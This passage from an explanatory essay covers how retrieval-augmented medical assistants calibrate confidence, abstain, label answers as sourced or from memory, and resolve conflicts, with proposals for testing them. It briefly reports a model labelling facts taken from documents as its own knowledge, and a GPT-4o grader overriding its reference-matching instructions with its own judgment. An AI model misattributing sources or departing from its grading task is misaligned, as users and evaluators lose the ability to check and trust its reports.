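ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in group b − average score in group b|

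Here n_b is the number of passages in group b and N is the total number of passages. On questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer from memory but not from the documents, the error was 0.09, meaning the scores were off by about 9 percentage points on average.

The trained model answered 76% of those questions correctly. FRONT, a method that cites only retrieved text, answered 56% correctly with the same base model. The questions covered general subjects, so the results may differ in medicine.

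The player would see something like "No. You have no spleen, so it can't rupture. (Model's general knowledge, 97% confident. No source found.)" She and her doctor would know which statement to question, and a surgeon might consider whether she has an extra spleen.

However, a model can label a fact it took from a document as its own knowledge, which hides a source the user could have checked. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the documents answered but the model could not answer on its own. About 10% of the passages that the trained 70B model presented as its own knowledge contained the right answer, which it had probably taken from the documents.

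The opposite error, presenting the model's memory as a source, would be worse. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) describes a medical system in which the model writes background documents to fill gaps in the search results, then combines both into one set of evidence. Unless the system records where each document came from, a user could mistake the model's text for a publication.

### Recognising when to abstain

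A system that abstains has to recognise when its documents don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing whether the retrieved text contains enough information to give a plausible answer, even if that text is wrong. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, so a system can run it while a user waits.

In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. A text stating only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient, but only for a reader who knows that no train runs from Texas to France, which the text doesn't state. Under the definition, a text is also insufficient if the question requires specialised knowledge that the text lacks. In effect, readers may supply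 everyday facts but not specialist ones, and whoever applies the test has to decide which facts are which. The player's missing spleen would probably count as everyday knowledge, and the extra spleen as specialist knowledge.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three standard datasets and found that retrieval made models abstain less often.

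| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents often supplied the answer. But when they didn't, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. The models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly, partly from memory, so always abstaining on such questions would discard many correct answers.

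Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence in a simple statistical formula that predicts errors. The system abstains when the predicted risk exceeds a limit its operator chooses. A hospital could set a stricter limit than a quiz website. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10%.

Newer models still differ in how readily they abstain. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if an abstract supported a claim, contradicted it or gave too little information. GPT-5.4 labelled 33% of the supported claims "not enough information". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, labelling 34% of the claims with too little information as supported. Their own system, which fetches the full paper when the abstract is inconclusive, was right on about 87% of 91 test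 claims. That was 4.5 percentage points, or about four claims, better than the best model using abstracts alone.

If the assistant abstained, the player would read: "The retrieved papers advise people with glandular fever to avoid contact sport. None of them covers people without a spleen." This is accurate and safer than treating a claim as refuted because the papers don't mention it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in the tests by Ai and colleagues. But it leaves her to work out an answer that the model could almost certainly have given.

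### When documents and memory disagree

A system that uses both retrieved evidence and its own prior knowledge needs a rule for when they conflict. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of biomedical claim checking, prompts the model to put retrieved evidence before prior knowledge whenever the evidence is sufficient. This makes sense for a new trial result, but in the player's case it could bring back the advice to rest if the model judged the general warning sufficient.

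Models also follow such rules unreliably. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, first established which answer a model consistently gave to a question, then showed it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it kept its answer in 89.2% of cases with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When the model was told to use only the passage, its memory still interfered, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with agreeing passages.

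Many of the questions had more than one defensible answer, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. In a medical assistant, though, either kind of interference makes a label such as "from the papers" or "from memory" unreliable.

One remedy is to collect the model's answer from memory separately from its answer based on the papers. Mo and colleagues had two small models answer from memory first, then gave them that answer along with the altered trials. This made the models slightly more cautious, but they still tended to accept the trials. Showing both answers to the user would avoid relying on the model to weigh them. The player would see that the papers advise rest, but that the model's general knowledge suggests otherwise because she has no spleen.

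### How to test such a system

A fair test should mix truths too obvious to publish with false statements that sound just as obvious. "People have three spleens" would be too easy to reject. True and false statements about a patient whose left leg was amputated above the knee, for example, can look very similar.

| Statement about the patient | Truth | What papers contain | What the system should do |
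|---|---|---|---|
| Can't break the left ankle | True | Probably nothing | Accept it, labelled as general knowledge |
| Can't feel pain in the left foot | False | Studies of phantom pain | Reject it and cite a study |
| Can't break the right ankle | False | Probably nothing | Reject it, labelled as general knowledge |
| May feel pain in the left foot | True | Studies of phantom pain | Accept it and cite a study |

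A system would fail on the first statement if it rejected everything it couldn't find, on the second if it accepted everything that sounds obvious, and on the third if it accepted everything no paper contradicts.

Medical fact-checking could supply such statements. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), annotators marked claims that no practical and ethical trial could test and explained why. Some of these claims will be too obvious to need a trial, as with parachutes, but others may concern rare diseases or harmful exposures. Testers would still have to search the system's collection of papers to confirm that none states the fact. Swapping items at random, as Li and colleagues did, easily produces false statements, but people would have to write most of the false statements that sound obvious. Testers could also use claims that doctors once thought obvious and trials later refuted,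 such as the benefit of stents for narrowed kidney arteries.

Testers could score verdicts by taking the share of true statements the system accepts and subtracting the share of false statements it accepts, with abstentions counted separately. They should also score the labels by checking whether each cited passage supports its statement and whether the statements marked as memory are absent from the documents.

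People should do at least some of this grading. Sun, Bai and Dredze had GPT-4o and people grade 50 answers simply by matching them to reference answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the people scored 0.90 with each other and 0.79 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o marked one answer about toothache wrong because the answer repeated dangerous advice from the passage, even though it matched the reference. If a model uses its own judgment in this way when grading obvious facts, it will mark a falsehood correct when the falsehood sounds obvious to both it and the system being tested.
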